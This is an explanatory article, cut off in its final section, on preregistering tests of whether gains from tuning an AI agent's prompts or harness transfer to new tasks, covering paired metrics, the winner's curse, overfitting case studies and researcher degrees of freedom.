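# Preregistering a Transfer Test for a Tuned AI Agent: Metric, Decision Rule and Minimum Trials

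## What a tuned agent, a transfer claim and a preregistration are

A preregistered transfer test is an experiment that checks whether tuning an AI agent on one set of tasks also improves its performance on new tasks. The researchers write down the method and the rule for deciding the result before running the experiment.

An agent here means a language model, or another learned policy, that works through a task in several steps, together with the software around it. That software, called the harness, includes the prompts, stored notes, tools and control code that determine what the model sees and can do. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold gap in performance on a single benchmark between harnesses around the same model. Gaps this large give developers a reason to tune their agents. A tuned agent is one whose harness or weights someone has changed to raise its score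 on a development set of tasks, and the baseline agent is the same agent before the change.

### How tuning works

The basic tuning loop is to propose a change to the agent, score the changed agent on development tasks, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat until the budget runs out.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Its system answers questions that need facts from more than one document, so it searches twice, and one prompt is used to write the second search query. That prompt began as a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The tuning program ran the system on a handful of tasks, had a second language model rewrite the prompt after seeing the transcripts and scores, and ran the new version on the same tasks. If the new version scored better than the one it was rewritten from, it joined a pool of candidates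 and was tested on a larger validation set. At the end, the program returned the candidate with the best average score on that set. The winning prompt fills most of a page. It instructs the model to look for documents the first search missed and not to paraphrase the question, and it includes a worked example: if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, search for the region.

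Other methods change more than a prompt. In Meta-Harness, a coding agent reads the code, scores and logs of every earlier candidate and writes a new harness program. A typical run evaluates about 60 candidates. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead. For a transfer test, all of these methods are equivalent because each is a search guided by scores on known tasks.

### What it means to say that the gain transfers

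Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, write the gain from tuning as a difference between two expected scores:

G = R(H) − R(H₀)

H₀ is the original harness, H is the tuned one, and R is the average score over all tasks of a given kind and over the agent's own randomness. The development set gives an estimate of G that is biased upward, because the tuning loop picked H for scoring well on those same tasks. A transfer claim is the claim that G is above zero on tasks the tuning loop didn't use.

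A transfer claim should specify whether the tasks, the model or both are new. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) describes a test on new tasks. It has twenty families of eight small web-page tasks each, with four families for training, four for choosing among candidates and twelve, or 96 tasks, for the final test. No family appears in two groups, so success on the final 96 cannot come from having seen a near-copy. *StarHarness* (2026) reports results on new models, using a harness tuned with GPT-5.4 and then run unchanged on others. On ITBench, one of its three benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B went from 25.6% to 70.0%. Lee and colleagues changed both tasks and models. They tuned a retrieval harness for olympiad mathematics on 250 problems with one model, then ran it on 200 new problems with that model and four others. The average gain over using no retrieval was 4.7 points.

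The same paper also reports a gain without claiming that it transfers. The harness was tuned and scored on the same 89 command-line tasks in the TerminalBench-2 benchmark, as the paper acknowledges. The resulting 76.4% pass rate applies to those tasks and does not show how the harness would do on others.

Held-out tasks (the ones kept out of tuning and selection) often share file layouts and formatting with the development tasks, and a tuned harness can exploit those similarities. Zhu and colleagues tested a harness produced by another tuning method, which had gained 8.57 points on 21 held-out programming tasks. When they changed only the formatting of the task descriptions and the order of fields in the tool output, the gain fell to 3.81 points. With so few tasks, these figures are rough.

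### Two agents on the same hundred tasks

A transfer test uses the same statistics as any comparison between two agents, so a real comparison can introduce them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models on 100 software engineering tasks, five times each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were the two leaders. Neither is a tuned version of the other, but that doesn't change the arithmetic.

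A trial is one complete run of one agent on one task, and the success rate is the share of trials that succeed. Counting only trials with full marks as successes, the rates were 26.6% for Opus and 23.4% for Astra. The benchmark's main score also gives partial credit, and on that measure Opus led by 3.6 points, 67.3% to 63.7%. Papers often call the single-attempt success rate pass@1, to distinguish it from pass@k, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts. The two measures can give different results on transfer. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) moved a tuned text-classification harness to three new datasets and found small pass@1 gains on two of them, but its pass@64 was below its baseline's on all three.

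The paired difference is the gap computed task by task and then averaged. Opus scored higher on 53 tasks, Astra on 41, and they tied on 6. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the benefit with school exams: if one student gets 50% on this year's paper and another gets 60% on last year's, perhaps last year's was easier, whereas the same ten-point gap on the same paper means more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is for a paired difference

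SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two agents' scores across tasks. Opus and Astra have standard errors of about 2.4 and 2.8 points, and r is 0.42. Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of 3.7 points for the difference; using it gives 2.8. That improvement costs nothing except running both agents on the same tasks.

A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true difference, roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If someone repeated the study many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. Vrdoljak and colleagues resampled the tasks 2,000 times and got an interval from −1.4 to +9.7 points, which includes zero.

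The definition specifies fresh tasks because a transfer claim is about tasks beyond the ones in the test. Rerunning the agents on the same 100 tasks would move Opus's score by only about 1.9 points either way, while drawing a different 100 tasks could move it by 4.7, so the 4.7-point figure is the relevant one.

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if there were no real difference between the agents. Vrdoljak and colleagues randomly swapped the labels "Opus" and "Astra" on each task, recomputed the average gap, and repeated this 20,000 times. This frequency, called the p-value, was 0.20. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05, so this difference is not significant.

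The two models may still differ, because the interval includes a lead of more than nine points. Statistical power is the probability that a design detects a true effect of a given size. With a standard error of 2.8 points, a true gap of 3.6 points would reach significance only about one time in four. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap the design would detect 80% of the time, is about 2.8 standard errors, or 8 points here. Detecting a 3.6-point gap 80% of the time would take nearly 500 tasks of the same kind. Anyone who tests a tuned agent on 100 tasks, hoping for a gain of three or four points, should expect an inconclusive result and can calculate this before running the test.

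### Preregistration, and two things people confuse with it

A preregistration is a dated, unalterable record of a study's plan, made before the study's data exist. Researchers usually enter their hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which timestamps the entry (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021, *Preregistering NLP research*). The short AsPredicted form has fields for whether any data already exist, the hypothesis, the main outcome and how to measure it, the conditions, the exact analyses, the rules for excluding observations, and the sample size. Stating the sample size in advance guards against optional stopping, where researchers keep collecting data until the result suits them.

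Preregistration separates confirmatory analyses, which researchers fix before seeing the data, from exploratory ones, which are all the rest. Exploration is legitimate and often produces good ideas, but a pattern found that way needs a fresh test before it counts as established. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, acknowledge that a search over model settings is hard to predict, and suggest either registering the search procedure or marking the search plainly as exploratory. The second option suits tuned agents well, because all tuning is exploratory and the held-out run is the confirmatory test.

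Preregistration allows changes to the plan. Any departure from the registered plan is called a deviation, and the final report has to state it and give the reason.

A held-out set is data kept back so that the tuning loop can't fit the answers. It doesn't limit what researchers do once the results arrive, so it isn't a preregistration, though people often confuse the two because both are meant to keep a test honest. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the problem of predicting how widely a social media post will spread. With the same data and model specification, accuracy is close to 100% when the question is whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, because hardly any post does, but the model explains only about 35% of the variation when the question is how many re-posts it will get. A researcher who has seen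 both results can publish the more impressive one.

A preregistration removes that choice, but it can't fix a held-out set whose tasks leaked into the tuning, so a transfer test needs both a preregistration and a clean held-out set. The HarnessMinusMinus team, for instance, froze the model, prompt, action budget and scorer before running its 96 test tasks. A freeze like that becomes a preregistration when a record the team can't edit shows what they froze and when.

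In a registered report, reviewers also judge the plan before the data exist, and if they accept it, the journal commits to publishing the result whatever it is. This addresses journals' preference for positive findings, which ordinary preregistration mostly does not. It also lets reviewers catch a bad design while there is still time to fix it. Machine learning workshops have used "pre-registered paper" for what psychologists call a registered report.

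### From clinical trials to machine learning

Preregistration began in clinical research, where government bodies introduced it. According to *A call for preregistration of in vitro research*, they set up public registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov, and registering eligible trials is mandatory in some places, including the United States.

Psychologists took up preregistration after an embarrassment in 2011, when Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future. Critics blamed loose practices such as running many analyses and reporting the ones that worked, but *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) notes that much of mainstream psychology used similar methods. Some of the first preregistered psychology studies appeared on the Open Science Framework in 2012, and in 2013 *Cortex* became the field's first journal to accept registered reports. (Parapsychologists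 had run a prototype of the registered report from 1976 to 1992.) Positive results then became rarer, at least where scrutiny was tight. One comparison that Wiseman and Watt cite found significant results in 44% of preregistered studies and 96% of others. Another, limited to studies on registries where nobody reviews the plan, found no significant difference. Neither comparison assigned studies at random, so the researchers who preregister may already be the more careful ones.

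Machine learning followed with a small trial in computer vision in 2019, then two workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, in 2020 and 2021. The organisers, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, complained in *The pre-registration workshop* that the field rewarded beating the best previous score, so negative results went unreported and other groups wasted effort repeating the experiments. Researchers submitted a protocol with no results, and reviewers assessed the argument and the experimental design.

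Proposals for particular subfields came out around the same time. Van Miltenburg and colleagues drafted questions for language research in 2021, after a search of the field's main paper archive found only four papers that mentioned preregistration. Hofman and colleagues proposed a two-stage form in 2023. Researchers fill in the first part before any training (the question, data, metrics and baselines) and the second after training but before testing (the final model, whether anyone has accessed the test data, and what has changed since the first part). This suits tuned agents because nobody can describe the final agent until tuning has finished. Six PhD students tried the form, and several had to be reminded to commit to one option instead of listing the ones they might try. They were then asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, and three described going back to the test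 data in ways that would have spoiled the estimate unless they reported every step. Registered experiments on AI agents themselves followed in 2026.

### What the plan has to contain

For a transfer test the registered plan comes down to four items.

1. The frozen agent and tasks: the exact tuned agent, the exact baseline agent, and the held-out tasks that both will attempt.
2. The metric: one primary measure on which the verdict depends, such as the paired difference in success rate.
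3. The decision rule: a statement of which results will count as transfer, which as no transfer and which as inconclusive, covering every result that could occur.
4. The trial floors: the minimum number of valid trials, tasks and tuning runs that must exist before anyone may give a verdict at all.

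## Why gains found by tuning shrink on new tasks

A tuned agent usually gains less on new tasks than on its development set, and sometimes it gains nothing. Transfer is the part of the development gain that carries over to new tasks. Some of the rest may be luck, because the tuning loop keeps whichever version scored best and some versions score well by chance. Some may come from memorised answers, if the loop copied solutions to development tasks into the prompt or notes. Some may be a real improvement that helps only on tasks like those in the development set, such as a rule about a file format that new tasks don't use.

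Each cause needs a different check. A larger development set reduces the effect of luck, and held-out tasks on other subjects make memorised answers useless. A narrow improvement is harder to catch, because its narrowness shows only if the held-out tasks differ from the development tasks in the way specified in the transfer claim.

### Selection on noise

Suppose a tuning loop produces m versions of an agent that are all equally good, with a true success rate θ. Each measured score contains a chance error with standard error s:

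score_i = θ + s · Z_i

Here each Z_i is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The loop returns the version with the highest score, and that score is on average

E[best score] = θ + s · κ_m, where κ_m = E[max(Z_1, …, Z_m)]

The winner's true success rate is still θ, so it looks s · κ_m too good. With one version κ is zero, because the error is as likely to be negative as positive. With seven versions, all seven errors are negative only one time in 128, so the top score almost always contains a positive error. The average size follows from the fact that the largest of m draws is below x with probability Φ(x)^m, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density:

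κ_m = ∫ x · m · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

This is about 1.35 for m = 7 and 2.5 for m = 100. Statisticians call the effect the winner's curse. The table gives its size in percentage points for agents with a true success rate of 50% and one trial per task.

| Versions compared | κ_m | 24 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 10.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 13.8 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
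| 60 | 2.32 | 23.7 | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25.6 | 12.5 | 5.6 |

The overstatement depends much more on the number of tasks than on the number of versions. Cutting the tasks from 500 to 24 multiplies it by more than four, while raising the versions from 7 to 100 nearly doubles it.

Real tuning runs are usually somewhat better than the table. The versions attempt the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks lifts all of them and has no effect on which one wins. Only the part of the error that differs between versions counts. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found that this part made up 44% to 60% of the error variance among rewrites of the same prompt, which would cut the overstatement by a quarter to a third. The versions also differ in true quality. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of d, measured scores have a standard deviation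 of √(s² + d²), and noise accounts for a share s² / (s² + d²) of the winner's lead over the average version. The expected overstatement is then

κ_m · s² / √(s² + d²)

When d equals s, this is 71% of the figure for equally good versions. When d is much larger than s, the version with the best score is usually one that really is better.

If most edits are harmful, a loop that accepts every edit that raises the score has a further problem, because it will accept some harmful edits by chance. An edit that truly lowers the success rate by one standard error will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured effect will be on average 1.53 standard errors higher than its true effect. Hu and Tang found that bad edits are common. After the first rewrite of a simple prompt, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites helped.

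### How large the overstatement is in practice

Hu and Tang had small language models rewrite their own instructions for classifying text and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a selection set. They then tested the final version on 600 questions that had not been used in this process. In the preregistered part of the study, the final version's accuracy was 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on the 600 unused questions when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

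They also ran GEPA, the prompt-rewriting program from the previous section, with 16 validation questions. On a question-classification dataset, the validation gain was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2. On bank customers' queries, the validation gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. On school mathematics, where the model already scored 95%, validation showed a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was actually 0.9 points worse. A large overstatement can therefore accompany a large real gain, a negligible one or a small loss, and you can't tell which from the validation score.

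Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead uses a statistical correction for the repeated use of a benchmark.

The same pattern appears with full agent harnesses. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), five frontier models tuned harnesses for four kinds of agent task. In 115 of 162 runs, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search. Selection would produce this drop, but so would a test set that happened to be harder than the validation set, and the researchers say they can't tell which was responsible.

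### A research agent with an answer key in its prompt

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate selection from memorisation in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used GEPA to tune an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. The agent has two system prompts, one for its planning component and one for its search component. Each report gets a reward between 0 and 1. A report with a wrong answer gets zero. Otherwise the reward depends on whether the cited links exist, whether the cited pages are relevant, whether they support the specific claims, and whether the citations are numbered properly. Language models judge relevance and support.

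The researchers grouped the questions by source article and put each group into a single set, so no topic appeared in more than one. There were 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 held-out tasks. GEPA wrote its prompts from the training tasks and chose from seven candidates, including the original prompt.

The winning prompts raised the validation reward by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874. On the held-out tasks, the reward rose by 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107), from 0.702 to 0.781. The tuned agent did better on 287 tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66. Two more tuning runs with different random seeds gave similar results.

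| Tuning run | Validation gain | Held-out gain (95% interval) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 (0.051 to 0.107) | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 (0.104 to 0.156) | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 (0.086 to 0.140) | 0.034 |

The held-out gain was positive every time and averaged 0.107, about half the average validation gain. So tuning worked, at least for new questions about the same collection of news.

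Tests by Lumer and colleagues gave little sign that memorisation explained the gap, even though nearly half the words in the winning prompts belonged to an answer key of training questions copied out with their answers and source links. They ran the original and tuned agents on the 24 training questions, where a useful key should have produced a large gain. The gain was 0.090, about the same as on the held-out tasks, and the tuned agent answered correctly no more often than the original. They also wrote 96 new questions about the training articles. A useful key should have produced a larger gain for articles whose answers it contained, but the gain was 0.071 for those articles and 0.154 for the others. These subsets are small and the agent attempted each question only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

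By design, the validation questions shared no topics with the training questions, so memorising the training answers was already unlikely to have raised the validation score.

Selection on noise is a better explanation. Rewards on individual tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.06. With seven equally good candidates, the winner's score would be about 0.08 too high. That is a high estimate, since the candidates shared tasks and some really were better than others. The winner scored 0.093 higher on validation than on the held-out tasks. The remaining 0.030 of the gap came from the original prompts, which happened to score lower on validation than on the held-out tasks. The gap also varied almost fivefold between runs, as we would expect from chance.

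Lumer and colleagues blame a small validation set and noisy judges, but they didn't test the first explanation directly by repeating the tuning with more validation tasks. In a smaller experiment, they had the judges score each report three times, and the gap was no narrower (0.049 against 0.043, with two tuning runs each). This suggests that the choice of 24 validation tasks mattered more than the judges' inconsistency, though two runs are too few to be sure. In the same experiment, when GEPA received only an overall score as feedback, instead of comments on each part of the reward, scores rose by an average of 0.040 on validation tasks but fell by an average of 0.021 on held-out tasks, so relying on validation alone can mislead.

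### The optimiser comparison on Terminal-Bench

A held-out result can also mislead when the held-out set is small or includes tuning tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) compared GEPA, Meta Harness and RELAI-VCL on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. RELAI-VCL could edit both prompts and code, but it rejected any change that broke a task the agent could already do. All three methods started from the same agent and had 200 runs to tune it on 12 tasks. In tests on 22 tasks, with two trials per task, the reported success rates were 56.8% for the baseline, 54.5% for GEPA, 68.2% for Meta Harness and 72.7% for RELAI-VCL. The researchers concluded that RELAI-VCL transferred best and that GEPA had overfitted.

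However, 12 of those 22 tasks were the tuning tasks, so only 10 were new. Wang and colleagues report a separate figure for the new tasks only for RELAI-VCL (65%), but subtracting the successes on the tuning tasks from the total for all 22 gives the others.

| Agent | Successes on 12 tuning tasks | Successes on all 22 tasks | Successes on 10 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 of 24 | 25 of 44 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
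| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 24 of 44 | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 30 of 44 | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 32 of 44 | 13 of 20 (65%) |

The top two swap ranks on the new tasks, but only one trial separates them. A success rate from ten tasks run twice has a standard error of at least 11 points, so their order means very little. Even GEPA's apparent harm is a difference of only three trials out of 20. All three researchers work for RELAI.ai, the company that built RELAI-VCL. They have published the tuned agents, so others could repeat the comparison with more tasks.

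The GEPA prompt itself is better evidence of overfitting. It grew from 5 lines to 103, named three tuning tasks and gave lessons for them, including the file path that one task's checking script required. Meta Harness, by contrast, kept generic code, such as a more reliable way to detect when a command had finished. That difference makes GEPA's weaker result on new tasks plausible, but 20 trials are too few to confirm it.

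A larger test of another method found no transfer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. They ran Agentic Harness Engineering, a method developed by another group, with three models. The average success rate on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after tuning. They attribute this to severe overfitting, but the gain was small even when they tuned and tested on the same tasks, with the average single-attempt success rate rising only from 67.6% to 69.7%. A test with 34 tasks would probably miss a two-point gain even if all of it transferred.

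### Forecasting rules tested on later years

In the studies discussed so far, the held-out tasks resembled the development tasks. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, used data from a later period to test what a search had found. A coding agent tuned a program that combines 23 professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth. The agent edited the program, measured its forecast error over 65 quarters ending in 2016, and kept each edit that reduced the error. Three independent searches ran 661 experiments in total.

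Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025, a further 36 quarters, only after the searches had finished, and then scored the three final programs on them. The figures below are errors relative to a simple average of the forecasts, so anything below 1 is an improvement.

| Search | Up to 2016 | 2017 to 2025 | 2017 to 2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
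| 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Every gain shrank over the full later period, and the third search produced a program worse than the simple average. A late addition to that program, which blended in a second forecasting method, helps explain why. It reduced the error on the old data from 0.869 to 0.808 but raised the error on the new data from 1.020 to 1.089. The second search also made a late addition, a correction for recent forecast errors, which reduced the old error from 0.869 to 0.510 and the new error from 0.990 to 0.811. Because both additions reduced the old error, the problem with the first one appeared only on the later data.

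The gains could have shrunk because of selection on noise, a change in the economy, or both. Leaving out the four pandemic quarters of 2020 restores almost all of the first search's gain, which suggests that unusual conditions explain much of its decline. None of the improvements is statistically significant, because 36 quarters are too few. Shin points out that a language model may already contain information about the holdout years, so keeping the data out of the agent's files doesn't guarantee a clean test.

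### Why reusing benchmarks has done less harm than expected

Machine learning researchers have tuned their models against the same public test sets for years, and the evidence mostly suggests that their reported progress is real, even though selection on noise should make some of it false. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews the two main studies. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the improvements from older models to newer ones largely carried over. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle machine learning competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

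Bertran and colleagues think this is because successful methods are simple to describe. They tested this with coding agents that spent up to several hundred rounds improving a machine learning model, checking each attempt against a validation set. Another model then summarised the winning method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data alone. Across eight datasets, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points along the way.

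A summary that short has little room for quirks of the validation set. The argument can be made exact. If a method must come from a list of M possible descriptions fixed in advance, and the validation set has n examples, then with probability 1 − δ the gap between validation accuracy and true accuracy is at most

√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

This is closely related to the winner's curse. For large m, κ_m is roughly √(2 ln m), and s is at most 1/(2√n), so s · κ_m is at most about √(ln m / 2n). In both formulas, the possible error grows slowly with the number of options, m, and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, n.

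The researchers also tried to make the explanation fail by giving the agents direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Fresh agents working from 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the validation performance at every one of those 38 points, but at only 6 of the other 64. So the false gains depended on details that didn't fit into a short summary.

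This evidence is reassuring for large benchmarks, but agent tuning usually happens under worse conditions. Excluding runs meant to overfit, the smallest validation sets in these experiments had 5,000 examples. At that size, s is at most 0.7 points, and the top score among 100 equally good versions would overstate true performance by less than 2 points. With 24 tasks, the overstatement would be more than 25 points. Tuned prompts can also be very long. The winning prompts in the deep-research study had about 3,600 words, easily enough to include answers to the tuning tasks.

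There is a more basic limit, which a larger validation set would not remove. Bertran and colleagues drew the training, validation and held-out examples for each dataset from the same source, and their formula assumes this. If P is the kind of task used in development and Q is the kind of task in the transfer claim, the total shrinkage has two parts:

development gain − gain on Q = (development gain − gain on P) + (gain on P − gain on Q)

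Short descriptions and large validation sets limit the first part but do not affect the second. For example, a one-line instruction to look in a particular folder would easily pass the compression test, but it could raise the success rate on every new task that uses that folder and do nothing on other tasks.

The second part can be large. In the formatting experiment from the previous section, changing only the layout of the task descriptions and tool output cut a harness's gain by more than half. Changing the model has a similar effect. When Ursekar and colleagues moved their tuned harnesses to two models not used in the tuning, every harness lost some of its gain on three of the four kinds of task. The fourth was an exception only because its starting harness didn't work at all, so any working harness counted as an improvement on every model.

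## What can still be chosen after the held-out results are seen

A clean held-out set keeps the tuning loop away from the test tasks, but the people running the test can still make defensible choices about how to run, score and analyse it after seeing the results. Methodologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. Each one adds another chance for an agent that didn't improve to look as if it did.

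### Eight choices in a finished test

Suppose a team runs a tuned agent and its baseline once each on 100 held-out tasks. The tuned agent solves 42, fails 48 and runs out of time on 10. The baseline solves 40, fails 58 and runs out of time on 2. If the team counts timeouts as failures, the gain is 2 points. If it excludes them, the tuned agent solves 42 of 90 tasks and the baseline 40 of 98, so the gain is 5.9 points. Rerunning the timed-out trials until they finish would also give a gain of about 5.9 points, if each agent's reruns succeed as often as its other trials. All three rules are defensible, because a timeout can come from a slow server or from an agent stuck in a loop.

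After seeing the held-out results, researchers can still choose what to exclude or retry, which metric to report and which tasks to count. On two of Kim and colleagues' new datasets, pass@1 rose while pass@64 fell, so the same runs could be reported as a success or a failure. In the Terminal-Bench comparison, RELAI-VCL ranked first across all 22 tasks but second across the 10 new ones.

The other four choices are easy to overlook. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the team can keep the old runs or start again. It can stop at the planned number of trials or, if the gain is nearly significant, add more. It can compare the tuned agent with the original agent as it was, or with the original agent given the same token budget as the tuned one. It can also choose how to word the claim. If the agent improves on web tasks but not on coding tasks, the team can report that "the improvement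 transfers to web tasks", even though it set out to test both.

### How the chances add up

Suppose tuning did nothing, and each way of analysing the results has a 5% chance of showing a gain anyway. With five independent analyses, the chance that at least one shows a gain is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 1 − 0.774 = 22.6%

With 14 it passes one half.

Real choices are rarely independent. For example, two ways of scoring the same trials use the same successes and failures, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If the five test results are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false success is about 17%. It falls to about 12% at a correlation of 0.8, and to 5% at a correlation of 1, because all five are then the same test.

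The number of analyses can grow quickly, however. Five choices with two options each make 32 possible analyses.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) estimated how much common practices in psychology inflate the false-positive rate. They generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect, analysed each in several ways, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level. The basic design had two groups of 20 observations.

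| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| A. Use either of two outcome measures (correlated at 0.5), or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add 10 observations per group if the first test isn't significant | 7.7% |
| C. Adjust for gender in either of two ways, or not at all | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
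| All four | 60.7% |

Four independent chances of these sizes would give a combined rate of about 36%. The simulated rate is much higher because the researcher can combine the options, testing any outcome with any adjustment, on any set of conditions, at either sample size. That allows up to 72 analyses.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show how convincing the result can look. They randomly assigned students to hear a song and then asked for their birth dates. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard an instrumental track (p = 0.040). That account is true but incomplete. The researchers had tested 34 students and dropped a third song, which left 20 in the comparison. They had also asked ten other questions and checked the results after roughly every ten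 participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, p was 0.33.

They mostly proposed disclosure. They wanted authors to fix the stopping rule before collecting data, then list every measure and condition and report the results with any excluded observations put back. They rejected the usual statistical correction for multiple tests because nobody can say how many analyses a researcher might have used. A plan written in advance avoids that difficulty because it allows only the analyses it names.

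### Why it happens without fishing

It's tempting to think that this affects only researchers who try analysis after analysis until one works. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a single analysis is enough. Write y for the data, φ for the choices about how to analyse them, and T for the resulting test. Besides the textbook case, in which only one test is possible, they distinguish three procedures:

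- T(y; φ): the researcher fixes φ in advance and runs one test.
- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Researchers accused of fishing usually reply, truthfully, that they ran only one test. That rules out the last case but not the middle one.

Running a single test can produce as many false positives as running several if the team chooses it after seeing the scores. Suppose half the held-out tasks are coding tasks and half are web tasks, and tuning helped with neither. The team sees a bigger gain on the web tasks, thinks of a good reason why the new harness should help there, and tests only those. If the coding tasks had looked better, it would have found a good reason to test those instead. If the two halves are equally noisy, the test comes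 out positive 9.75% of the time rather than the intended 5%, because it succeeds whenever a test on either half would have.

Gelman and Loken's examples come from psychology. Two 2013 papers in the same journal linked fertility to women's behaviour, one to the colour of their shirts and the other to how they planned to vote. The shirt study compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while the voting study compared days 7 to 14 with only days 17 to 25. Both found significant results. Gelman and Loken accept that the shirt researchers had a hypothesis in advance, but a general hypothesis can be tested in many ways. A p-value describes how often a procedure would produce such a result across all possible data sets, so it means little unless the researchers can say what they would have done with the others.

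Where new data are easy to get, they recommend an open-ended first study followed by a second with a preregistered protocol. They cite Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgement and then repeated the study before publishing. The repeat had over 99% power to detect an effect as large as the first, but it gave p = 0.59. Tuning an agent and then running a preregistered held-out test has the same two-part structure.

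### Vaccaro's catalogue for agent experiments

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), an ICML position paper, applies these ideas to studies that use AI agents as participants, for example in economic games or moral dilemmas. These studies leave the researcher many choices, as human experiments do, but are much cheaper to rerun. Ordinary benchmarks are also cheap to rerun, but their tasks and metrics are fixed. A researcher running an agent experiment can try another version in seconds for a few cents without reporting it in the published paper. Vaccaro lists 31 choices in seven groups.

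| Group | Choices |
|---|---|
| Agent selection | Model family; model version; sampling parameters; inference budget; fine-tuned or base model |
| Scaffolding and environment | Memory; tools and sandbox; placement of instructions in system or user messages; number and roles of agents; request timing and batching |
| Prompts | Wording; worked examples; context length; retrieved documents; order of instructions |
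| Design | Tasks; stimuli; number of samples per condition |
| Response processing | Parsing; refusals; validity criteria; retries |
| Analysis | Outcome definition; aggregation; statistical test; covariates; selection among many metrics; exclusions |
| Reporting | Leaving out unfavourable results; presenting exploration as planned; hiding pilot studies |

A transfer test has an advantage over many of the behavioural experiments in Vaccaro's paper because it has a held-out set. Freezing the tuned agent before the test fixes its prompts and most of its scaffolding. But after seeing the held-out results, researchers can still choose the model version, the inference budget, the number of samples and the subset of tasks, as well as how to process responses, analyse the results and report them.

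#### The anchoring simulation

To show how far such choices can move a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The design crossed nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

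9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications

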